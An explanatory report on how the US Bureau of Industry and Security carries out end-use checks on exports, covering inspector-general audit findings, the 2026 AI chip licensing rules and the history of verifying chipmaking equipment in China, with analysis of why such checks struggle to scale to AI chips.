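# End-Use Checks on Lithography Equipment and Why They Do Not Scale to Millions of AI Chips

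## What are end-use checks, lithography machines and AI chips?

An end-use check is a US government check on a foreign party to an export, normally made by an official who visits that party. The visit takes place either before the sale, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are there and are being used for the purpose the exporter declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs these checks for commercial goods that also have military uses.

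Two such goods are central to US policy on artificial intelligence. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and no factory can make advanced chips without them. AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of both, largely to keep Chinese companies from obtaining the computing power needed for the most capable models. The two are very different to inspect, because a lithography machine stands in a known factory and rarely moves, while AI chips sell in the millions and are small enough to carry in a bag.

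### Licenses and the two kinds of check

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology. Besides exports, the EAR govern reexports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. They also cover many foreign-made goods, because the "foreign direct product rule" lets BIS control items that foreign companies make with US technology, software or tools. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the example of a Japanese toolmaker that would need a BIS license to ship certain equipment to China if it had used US machines, software or chips to build it. The rule matters just as much for AI chips,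 which US firms such as Nvidia design but Taiwanese factories mostly produce.

A license is BIS's permission for a particular export. Most exports don't need one. Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS restricts some items, such as the most advanced lithography machines, based on their technical properties. It restricts some buyers by naming them on the Entity List. Exports to these foreign parties need a special license, which BIS often refuses. BIS also restricts some uses, so a machine that wouldn't otherwise need a license needs one if the buyer is likely to make advanced AI chips with it.

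BIS and other agencies review license applications under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" is a strong default of refusal that the applicant must overcome. "Case-by-case" review has no such default. If BIS approves an application, it can attach license conditions, such as limits on who may use the item or what they may make with it.

A pre-license check is done during the license review, before anything ships, to establish whether the buyer exists, whether its business fits the order, and whether it seems reliable. A post-shipment verification is a check on the item itself after delivery. Export control officers, who are BIS officials posted at US embassies and consulates, carry out most checks of both kinds. Both are limited by their timing, since a favorable pre-license check can't establish what the buyer will do once the goods arrive, and a favorable post-shipment verification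 applies only to the day of the visit.

### What a lithography machine does

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. According to IAPS, workers and robots move the wafer between dozens of distinct machines over hundreds of steps. Lithography is the step that sets each layer's pattern. Another machine first coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. The lithography machine then directs light onto a mask, a plate that carries the design of one layer, and its optics project a smaller image of the design onto the film. It repeats the exposure until the pattern covers the whole wafer. A developer washes away part of the film, other machines etch or deposit material in the openings, and the cycle starts again for the next layer.

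How fine the pattern can be depends mainly on the wavelength of the light. Engineers use a simple approximation:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. The factor k reflects how well the fab has tuned its process, and for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25.

Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. The best are immersion machines, which reach an NA of 1.35 by holding a film of water between the lens and the wafer. With k at 0.3, the formula gives features of about 43 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers. Glass and air absorb that light, so these machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Their standard NA is only 0.33, but their wavelength is so much shorter that the same k gives features of about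 12 nanometers.

The gap is smaller in practice than the formula implies, because a fab can split one layer's pattern over several DUV exposures and print finer features than one exposure allows. This takes longer and spoils more chips. China has no EUV machines to use instead. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and in 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch government to block their sale to China. According to IAPS, Chinese firms can still make some AI chips with older machines and less efficient processes, but the chips are of lower quality and the quantity is small, equal to 1–2% of US companies' production in 2026.

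Among lithography machines, the immersion DUV type poses the main difficulty for end-use checks because it can make ordinary chips for cars and appliances and, with repeated exposures, advanced chips. An inspector who confirms that the machine is in the right fab still does not know which kind it is making.

### From chip to rack

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H200 is a processor packaged with stacks of fast memory. Manufacturers mount the chips on boards, typically eight H200s to a board, and build each board into a server, a computer with its own ordinary processors, power supplies and network connections. Data center staff then bolt the servers into racks, which are steel cabinets about as tall as a person or taller, and cable the servers together so that many chips can work on one task.

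With Blackwell, the generation after the H200, Nvidia began selling whole racks as single products. Its NVL72 rack links 72 Blackwell chips, spread over 18 removable trays, so closely that software can treat them almost as one processor. A large data center holds many hundreds of racks. Staff can still slide a tray out of a rack or take a board out of a server, and the chips on it will work elsewhere if the new owner has suitable equipment.

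One company may own the data center building, another the servers, and a third may run a cloud service on them that rents computing time to remote customers. The EAR classify AI chips under one entry and computers that contain them under another, so a controlled chip is still controlled after it is built into a server.

### Location, user and use

Verifying an export may therefore mean finding out where the item is, who has it, or how it is being used. The answer to one of these questions often does not settle the others.

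An inspector can check location physically by finding a machine or server, reading its serial number and comparing it with the shipping records. Checking the user also requires ownership records, contracts and payment records, because the named user may be a shell company or an affiliate of a restricted firm. IAPS reports that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has used sprawling networks of affiliated firms to get around controls on buyers and gain access to immersion DUV machines. In such a case, a restricted company can benefit from a machine even when the machine is at the location listed in its paperwork.

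Use is even harder to check, because it can change without the equipment moving. A fab can switch a DUV machine from one product to another, and a data center can switch a chip from one customer's work to another's in seconds with no visible change to the rack.

For AI chips, US rules long left this last gap open on purpose. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a controlled chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in a third country. Even a perfect record of every chip's location would not have revealed this, because the chip was somewhere it was allowed to be. BIS closed much of this gap only in November 2026.

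### Which AI chip exports need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set worldwide licensing tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For the next year and a half, exporters were unsure which parts of the older rules still applied.

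Two 2026 rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set most of the current policy. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, covers sales to China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, is an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect while the agency still accepts comments. It uses the terms "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips because an executive order replaced the term "AI" in such documents. A Morrison Foerster client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how the new rule fits with the old ones.

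The rules sort countries into groups. D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile proliferation concerns, including several Gulf states. As of early December 2026, the rules for advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them are as follows.

| Export | License needed? |
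|---|---|
| To China or Macau, chips up to about the level of the H200 | Yes. Case-by-case review if the chips ship from the United States and the exporter makes the required certifications; otherwise a presumption of denial |
| To China or Macau, more powerful chips such as Blackwell | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| To other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Yes |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets reporting rules |
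| To any other country, for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| To any country, for a data center that the exporter knows will supply large amounts of computing power to such companies | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| To any country, for a party on the Entity List | Yes |
| To all other countries and buyers, for example a German company in Germany | Generally no |

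Before January 15, 2026, applications to sell H200 chips to China faced a presumption of denial. Under the new policy, applications are reviewed case by case if the chip is below two limits. The first is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The second limit is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 has 4,800.

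In return, applicants must certify that they meet several conditions. Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of the same product shipped to customers in the United States, and they may not delay US orders. The recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, or a representative sample from each batch, before export.

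Under these safeguards, the laboratory can establish what the chips are while they are still on US soil. But once the chips reach China, verifying where they are, who uses them and for what depends on the recipient's own procedures and any checks BIS makes. The rule commits BIS to routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate".

The November rule adds the five countries in the table because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Diversion means moving an exported item to a user, place or purpose that the rules do not allow. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other officials. Companies with US headquarters are exempt, so a US cloud company can bring controlled chips into Malaysia without a license. An officer then has no license conditions to check, and the government receives a report instead.

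The rule's other main element covers remote access. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. At the H200's rating, the threshold is about 760 chips, or 95 servers of eight. Morrison Foerster point out that the total includes "linked" data centers that share work as one system, and that the control also applies when a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already served them at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

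Violations of this new control are much harder for BIS to detect than a missing server. An officer could count every rack in a building and still not know what share of the computing power goes to a Chinese customer, or how much the same customer uses at a linked site in another country. The control also requires no license for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show users of shops and social media. An officer would therefore need to know whether a customer is using the chips to rank products, which may be allowed, or using the same chips to train a language model, which may not be.

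Some of this may soon change. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, and Congress is considering stricter limits on chip sales to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. This would replace the current presumption of denial with a prohibition that BIS could not waive case by case. By December 9 the package was on a fast track but had not yet become law, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). Lawmakers of both parties had questioned whether the leadership of Nvidia, where Huang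 is chief executive, had complied with export control laws.

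## How is an end-use check carried out?

The most detailed public accounts of end-use checks come from auditors. The Commerce Department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, examined the checks once in 2020 and twice in 2026. The inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement*, published in May 2026, divides a check into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting.

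The May audit concerned Russia and Belarus, on which the United States imposed strict export controls in February 2022. Because BIS refuses licenses to ship the controlled goods there, its staff mainly looked for goods that might reach Russia through other countries. BIS recorded 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 (October 2021 to September 2023). The auditors reviewed 157 in detail: all 132 that had ended without a favorable rating, and 25 favorable ones picked by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks and the supervisors who had approved them. Because most of the 157 lacked a favorable rating, percentages from this group don't apply to all 676.

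### Targeting

A check begins with an export compliance specialist, a BIS employee who searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky exports. BIS sets priorities for the search each year, such as goods with both civilian and military uses, or shipments to regions of strategic concern. For a pre-license check, the specialist chooses a foreign company from pending license applications. For a post-shipment verification, the specialist chooses from past exports, including those that needed no license. The search could go back five years, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State could also request checks, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020).

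Suppose a specialist notices that a new trading company in Istanbul has bought US electronic components of a type that Russia seeks for its missiles. The specialist proposes a post-shipment verification and, once a supervisor approves it, asks the exporter for the paperwork:

- the face of the export license, if there is one, with all its conditions
- the export declaration
- shipping documents such as the invoice, the purchase order and the bill of lading or air waybill, which is the carrier's receipt for the cargo
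- a description of the product, with technical specifications and pictures if possible

An officer can use these papers to work out how many components should have arrived, what they look like and what the buyer is allowed to do with them, but BIS doesn't require specialists to obtain them. Sometimes the papers resolve the specialist's doubts and no visit is needed.

The auditors found that the choice of targets depended heavily on which specialist made it. One specialist searched for shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most specialists did not know about BIS's annual guidelines or did not use them, and none carried out a risk assessment for their region. They also kept no records of their analysis, so a supervisor could not later find out why they had picked one shipment over another.

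Much of the work was manual. The specialists filtered millions of shipping records, a search that a senior BIS official compared to finding a needle in a haystack, and tracked what they found in spreadsheets. BIS's case management system, which was built to track investigations, can't combine data from different sources or suggest shipments to check. After selecting a shipment in an export database, a specialist has to retype its details into the case management system. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain databases, so they worked from spreadsheets that more experienced colleagues had prepared.

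These habits limit what anyone can learn from the results. If BIS chose shipments at random, the share with bad results would estimate the share of all shipments that had been diverted. If it chose them by a consistent measure of risk, the results would at least show how good that measure was. BIS can draw neither conclusion when specialists search in different ways and keep no notes. The auditors concluded that it had "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance.

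### Scheduling and inspection

Next, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming. Whoever will make the visit then arranges it with the US embassy and the host government. So the company often knows in advance, which makes the visit easier to organize but gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

In Istanbul, the visitor would probably be the export control officer at the US consulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page describes these officers as BIS special agents who join the Commerce Department's Foreign Commercial Service for a limited appointment. They made about 88 percent of all checks in fiscal 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. For places that no officer covers, BIS can send a "Sentinel" team, usually two special agents from the United States. These teams also meet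 host government officials and teach foreign companies about the export rules, according to BIS's *Sentinel Program* (2015) page. They visit many companies on one trip, and the 2020 auditors counted at least 42 checks from a single trip to Israel in November 2015. The auditors also noted that commercial officers, embassy staff whose main job is to promote US exports, did some of the checks.

In a pre-license check, the officer has no goods to inspect and can judge only the company. In a post-shipment verification, the officer also asks to see the goods, compares them with the shipping papers and asks how the company is using them. If there is a license, the officer checks that the company has followed the license conditions, according to the International Trade Administration's *India Country Commercial Guide*. Officers may take photographs and collect emails and shipping documents as evidence.

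The Istanbul company is a trading company, so it may well have resold the components. If it has, the officer needs sales records or other evidence of who has them now. Unless BIS arranges a second visit to the next buyer, the check starts to depend on the company's own documents.

### Ratings and documentation

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The table shows what each rating means, what action should follow, and how many of the 676 checks relating to Russia and Belarus received that rating.

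| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The company is using the item in line with the license and the export rules | Nothing further | 544 |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use | Put the company on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Put the company on the watch list and, where the circumstances warrant it, nominate it for the Unverified List | 94 |

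An unverified rating can result from different situations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) gives several examples. The company may not be at its stated address or answer its telephone. The host government may ignore the bureau's request to schedule the visit. Or the company may receive the officer but fail to produce the goods or any documents showing where they went. The same rating can therefore apply to a missing company that was a front for smugglers and to an honest company whose government ignored the request.

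The specialist enters the results, the recommended rating and any follow-up actions into the case management system. A supervisor then decides the final rating and closes the check. BIS's guidance sets deadlines for submitting a check for closure, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), which covered checks in China and Hong Kong. The specialist has ten days after receiving the officer's results if the check is favorable, and five days if it is unfavorable or unverified.

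Supervisors often made their decisions without seeing the evidence. For 111 of the 157 checks that the May auditors reviewed, or 71 percent, specialists had not put shipping records, other supporting records or evidence from the visit into the system. When the auditors asked, specialists produced additional documents for 79 of the 111 checks. For seven checks, they could find no documents, not even the trip report.

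Part of the problem lay in BIS's guidelines, which required specialists to file the trip report but did not explicitly require them to file anything else. A supervisor who reads only the officer's summary cannot tell whether the photographs and invoices support it. A colleague who wants to compare two shipments to the same company may find that the papers from the first were lost when the specialist who handled it left BIS.

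### What happens after a bad result

BIS gives extra scrutiny to license applications that involve a company on its internal watch list. An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry, after which BIS may open a criminal or administrative case. Both the listing and the lead depend on the specialist acting after the check, and the auditors found that specialists often acted late or not at all.

Specialists promptly added the party to the watch list in only 26 of the 94 unverified checks. In 53 cases they took at least 60 days, with the longest delay reaching 706 days, and in the other 15 they had not added the party. BIS told the auditors that a specialist should add a party within days. During a delay, a company that an officer could not find could apply for a license without being flagged by the watch list. Specialists added 19 parties only after the auditors asked whether they were on the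 list. Of the 38 unfavorable checks, seven had no investigative lead.

Nominations to the Unverified List were rarer still. Under BIS's guidelines, certain circumstances could warrant a nomination, which leaves specialists some discretion. None of the 29 unverified checks from fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of the 65 from fiscal 2023 did. Specialists told the auditors they should have nominated parties in 19 of the other cases. In one of these, a company had not responded to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

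Unlike the watch list, the Unverified List is public and restricts trade directly. When a listed party is involved, exporters can't use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled goods without an individual license. For goods that need no license, the exporter must first get a signed statement from that party. The current rule, the eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, requires the party to name the end use, end user and country of destination, and to agree not to pass the goods to anyone the rules prohibit. The party must also agree to cooperate with checks on any item subject to the EAR from its transactions in the past five years.

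A listed company can therefore still buy many US goods, but with more paperwork and under more suspicion. BIS normally removes a company from the list after completing a check and confirming that the company is genuine. In April 2025, BIS added 18 parties and removed five, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 18 Entities Added to Unverified List*. Six of the new parties were in Finland and five in China.

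In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a stronger penalty for cases where a host government prevents the visit. Its *BIS Export Enforcement Year Review 2022* describes a two-step policy in which BIS first puts the company on the Unverified List, then moves it to the Entity List if the government continues to obstruct the check. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) reported that BIS could take the second step if it could not carry out its check within 60 days.

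The second step requires a majority vote of a committee with members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. Under the policy, a company can lose much of its access to US goods because of something its government did. BIS reasons that it can't prevent diversion at a site its officers can't visit, whoever is to blame. All 31 parties that it added to the Unverified List that October were in China, where the government controls officers' access.

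### How far the findings reach

Some of the May audit's findings may apply only to Russia and Belarus. BIS attributed the late watch-list entries to the heavy workload at the height of the new sanctions, and the number of related checks did rise from 174 in fiscal 2022 to 502 in fiscal 2023. The checks also looked for one kind of diversion, so the share of bad results is a poor guide to what officers would find at, say, data centers in Malaysia.

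The faults in targeting and record-keeping affect checks on all kinds of goods, because BIS uses the same guidelines and case management system for all of them. The lack of a complete written procedure, which the auditors saw as the cause of much of the inconsistency, also affects all checks. Specialists learned about changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, mostly by email or on the job.

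The 2020 audit had already found many of the same problems in checks from around the world. It covered fiscal years 2015 to 2017, well before the sanctions. Specialists were using different search methods then too, and they often recorded their reasons for a check inaccurately. For each of the five BIS targeting criteria the auditors tested, specialists had entered the matching reason for at most 66 percent of the checks that met it. The system also showed the same opening and closing date for 1,440 of 3,106 checks, so managers could not tell how long the work had taken.

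Results from Sentinel trips arrived especially late. The teams had 30 days after each trip to submit a report, but they met this deadline for only 10 of 39 trips. For seven trips, specialists entered the checks into the system more than a year after the team returned. The auditors also found 27 checks that had results but no final rating. Two of these concerned exports from 2010 and 2011 and were still open in April 2018. The government generally has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so it may have lost the chance to act on anything those two checks revealed.

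BIS generally agreed with the three recommendations in the 2020 audit and wrote new guides for its staff. When the auditors returned, they found that the guides explained how to enter data into the system but gave little help with choosing risky shipments to check.

The June 2026 audit shows how these weaknesses affect checks in China and Hong Kong, which matter most for chip controls. BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications there between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and the auditors found 99 still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, which involved goods worth about $1.75 million in total. Officers had completed most of the other 76, but specialists had not submitted them for closure. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

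Because of these delays, specialists had not opened investigative leads for five checks or added Chinese parties from 13 checks to the watch list. BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. Their system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to open the records one by one. So even a visit with a clear result may not affect the company's next purchase.

### BIS's response

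BIS accepted four of the May audit's six recommendations in a March 2026 letter. It agreed to write a full policy for choosing and documenting checks, train staff in it, target shipments more systematically, and require supervisors to confirm that follow-up actions have taken place. It rejected a proposed study of the cost of replacing its manual methods because it was already working on automated tools as funding allowed. The auditors accepted this and marked the recommendation as implemented. BIS also accepted both recommendations in the June audit, which call for closer monitoring of open checks and regular reports to the head of export enforcement. It objected to the finding that it had not taken adequate action on China, because end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement work.

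BIS's main dispute with the May auditors was over how few exports it checks. They had written that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year, and that this gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. BIS replied that most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction, and that many others, such as farm products, pose no security risk. It added that the number of checks depends on its travel funds and its staff, then 11 export control officers and one analyst. BIS has a point about the comparison with all exports. The share of high-risk shipments that officers check would be more useful, but neither BIS nor the auditors gave that figure.

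BIS also argued that the checks work, since almost 20 percent of those relating to Russia and Belarus had a result other than favorable. But most of these results were unverified, meaning the officer could not complete the check. Officers found signs of a violation in 38 of 676 checks, or just under 6 percent. Even a high rate of bad results would show only that specialists can find suspicious companies, not how many they miss.

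The other recommendation BIS rejected was to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS answered that the number depends on the administration's priorities and where BIS officers can get access, and that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush their visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan, and that Congress had recently funded more officers. The office asked BIS to reconsider.

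## How has the United States checked chipmaking equipment in China?

Since at least the 1990s, the United States has let many Chinese fabs buy American chipmaking equipment under license conditions. It has struggled to verify that the fabs comply, because US officials can inspect a site in mainland China only if the Chinese government agrees. Most public information about the early checks comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress and reported on the subject in 2002, 2004 and 2008.

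### Limits on feature size

In fiscal years 1997 to 2000, the US government approved about 65 percent of license applications for chipmaking equipment for China, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Measured by value, it denied 0.4 percent. Agencies can also return an application without a decision. Senior officials told GAO that they aimed to keep Chinese fabs at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the most advanced commercial fabs. Each generation is a step down in the size of the features a fab can make. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that this was US policy, although Commerce acknowledged in the same comments that it limited certain exports in this way.

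The license conditions for a machine typically set a minimum feature size for the chips the fab could make with it, ruled out certain kinds of chip, and specified which customers could or could not buy the chips. For example, a license might let a fab use an etching machine only for chips with features of 250 nanometers or larger. The fab could then make simple chips for televisions, but not the finer chips the agencies wanted to restrict.

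Feature size is much harder to confirm than a machine's location, because the same machine can make chips with different feature sizes and its model number doesn't show which size it is making. Industry experts told GAO that the equipment in China's newest fabs was designed for features of 250 to 180 nanometers, but that engineers could tune it to make features of 180 to 130 nanometers, and sometimes smaller.

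The officer could ask to see finished chips, but the fab would choose which ones to hand over. The officer would also need access to an electron microscope, because a feature of 180 nanometers is more than 500 times narrower than a human hair. An officer with the right training could learn more from the machine's settings, the masks in use and the production records. But a fab that knows the date of the visit can run a permitted product that day.

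GAO found that US officials in China had not carried out any end-use checks on chipmaking equipment in the previous five years. In January 2002, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement told a US commission on China that the Chinese government dictated the schedule for end-use checks. Most of the checks it had allowed were on high-performance computers. Congress had ordered Commerce to check these computers, but the United States no longer controlled those models. About 700 checks of all kinds were outstanding, and Commerce could not prioritize the most important ones.

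Visits would also have covered only some of the machines in a Chinese fab. In 1998, the United States refused to let the American company Emcore sell an advanced deposition machine, which lays thin films of material, to a research institute in China. The German company Aixtron then sold the institute a similar machine, which came with no US license conditions for a US officer to enforce. The same was true of most advanced lithography machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) notes that the last competitive American maker of lithography machines was sold to a Dutch company in 2001, which left Japan and the Netherlands as the leading suppliers. The early US checks on chipmaking equipment therefore mainly concerned other machines, such as those that deposit and etch material.

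### What visits could confirm

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined post-shipment verifications of all kinds of goods with both civilian and military uses, so its figures are evidence about the method in general rather than about fabs. It covered fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and 14 "countries of concern", including China, India, Israel and Russia. Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for exports to these countries, 2,644 of them for China, and completed 428 verifications, or about 6 percent of the number of licenses. The share of licenses checked was slightly lower, because some of the verifications were of goods that had not needed a license.

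Ninety-nine percent of the licenses had conditions. A senior Commerce official explained in 2002 that conditions resolve concerns that might otherwise lead agencies to refuse an export. If nobody checks compliance with the conditions, the agencies have approved exports based on promises they can't verify.

Officials rated 82 percent of the 428 verifications favorable, but they gave 62 of those favorable ratings, about 18 percent, without seeing the item. In 104 cases, they visited the importer rather than the company using the goods. One Russian importer had sent all but one of its thermal imaging cameras out for demonstrations across the country, so the agents relied on the company's word and rated the check favorable. Commerce later agreed that such ratings were wrong and said new guidance would prevent them.

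Officials also lacked technical training. GAO surveyed the 35 Commerce special agents who had taken part in the checks, and 26 replied. More than three quarters of those who replied had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security or several other fields. Together, these fields accounted for 89 percent of the verifications in countries of concern. The survey did not test ability, and some agents may have learned on the job. But an agent who has never studied electronics probably could not tell from a fab's production records whether the fab has kept to a limit on feature size.

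The companies often knew little about their obligations. Commerce issued each license to the exporter, who had to tell the customer about the conditions but could do so orally. GAO visited or interviewed 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia that had undergone checks. Only five had a copy of their license conditions. Another 13 said they knew about the conditions but had nothing in writing, and an Indian company produced its sales contract, believing it contained them. US officials had not mentioned the conditions at nine of the 25 companies. The sample is too small to estimate how many buyers knew their conditions, but it shows that officials did not always check the conditions before giving a favorable rating.

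A visit in February 2003 went much better. Commerce assembled a team of engineers from its own staff and the Defense Department to check chipmaking equipment in China. The engineers spent a day learning about the machines and how to tell whether the buyer was complying, then examined the equipment and concluded that the buyer had followed the license conditions. GAO does not explain what they measured, so it is hard to judge how strong that conclusion is. But the case suggests that specialists can check at least some technical conditions if a government is willing to send them.

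Commerce objected that GAO expected too much of these verifications, arguing that one is an effective way to confirm delivery and use at "one point in time" but not a "lifetime guarantee of compliance", and that other enforcement tools cover what it cannot. GAO replied that Commerce's own guidance called these checks the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export. Commerce's point matters most for limits on feature size, which a fab can violate the day after a visit.

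Commerce accepted all three of GAO's recommendations. It agreed to train its teams before each trip, have them check the license conditions, and require exporters to give buyers the conditions in writing. As of December 2003, two agents had received the new training.

### The End-Use Visit Understanding

Even well-trained officials could not do checks where they had no access, and access varied widely. In 2003, Hong Kong let US officials check whatever they wanted without notifying the authorities. Mainland China required them to follow set procedures and, according to the Commerce Department, limited the number of checks each year.

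In 2004, the United States and China signed the End-Use Visit Understanding, which set out procedures for post-shipment verifications in China and increased the number that China would allow. The text is classified, so the public doesn't know how many visits it permits, how much notice the United States must give, or who may attend.

One requirement is public because it also appears in US export rules. For certain licensed goods worth more than $50,000, the exporter must obtain an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce before shipment. The statement, signed by the importer, identifies the importer, exporter and end user, and gives the goods' description, intended use, quantity and value.

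Suppose an American company sells a deposition machine to a fab in Shanghai. The ministry issues the statement, and the company ships the machine. If BIS later asks to see the machine, the ministry has a record of the sale and can't easily claim that it has never heard of the buyer. But the Chinese government also learns in advance which shipments US officials may want to inspect, and US officials may have no agreed way to inspect a shipment that lacks a statement.

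Visits remained uncommon after the understanding. GAO reported that Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials for China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007. Of these, 903, or about 62 percent, had a condition requiring Commerce to carry out a post-shipment verification. Meeting that condition would have taken about 150 visits a year.

Commerce told GAO how many visits took place but did not let it publish the number, so GAO could say only that checks on this equipment "remain limited". Commerce argued that the figures would show potential violators which countries and goods it checks most. This is a reasonable concern, since smugglers could use the figures to estimate their chances of being caught. But without them, the public cannot tell whether the government did the checks that it had made a condition of its licenses.

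### Validated end users

In June 2007, BIS began letting trusted buyers in China receive listed items without individual licenses. A company approved as a validated end user could receive these items from any US exporter for as long as it kept that status. To apply, it had to name the items it wanted and the sites where it would use them, and agree to visits by US officials. Commerce then examined the company's ownership, its record with earlier licenses and any intelligence about it. A committee from several departments had to approve the application unanimously.

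BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. Three of them could receive chipmaking equipment or materials: the Chinese subsidiary of the American toolmaker Applied Materials, and the chipmakers Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC. The five companies received 18 percent of licensed US exports to China by value in 2006. Commerce hoped that spending less time on them would let its staff examine unfamiliar buyers more closely.

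The program replaced checks on individual shipments with reviews of whole companies. Validated end users had to keep records and use the goods only at approved sites and only for civilian purposes. Commerce could also limit the technical parameters of the chips they made. It planned to review each company every six months using public information, company reports, intelligence and, once shipments had begun, export data. If this information raised concerns, the committee could order an on-site review, in which officials might compare a fab's customer list with its orders. If complete, such records are better evidence of what a fab makes than a look at a machine.

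*In China We Trust?* (Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, January 2008) argued that two of the five companies should not have qualified as validated end users. China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group that also made military electronics, held a majority stake in one of them, Hua Hong NEC, through a chain of companies. The report warned that a validated end user could order more equipment than it needed and pass the surplus to a military affiliate. It showed that the two companies had such affiliates but did not show that anyone had diverted goods.

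In the same month that BIS approved the first five companies, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese entities from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. The companies therefore needed the ministry's approval to allow the on-site reviews they had promised the United States. China also asked the US Commerce Department not to approve any more validated end users until the two governments had agreed on terms for the reviews.

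Commerce fell back on the 2004 understanding, but that understanding depended on End-User Statements, which the new program did not require. In April 2008, Commerce asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. It also requested one on-site review, which the two governments agreed to postpone while they negotiated. When GAO's staff visited Beijing in March 2008, the US export control officer there told them she did not know of any procedures for such reviews.

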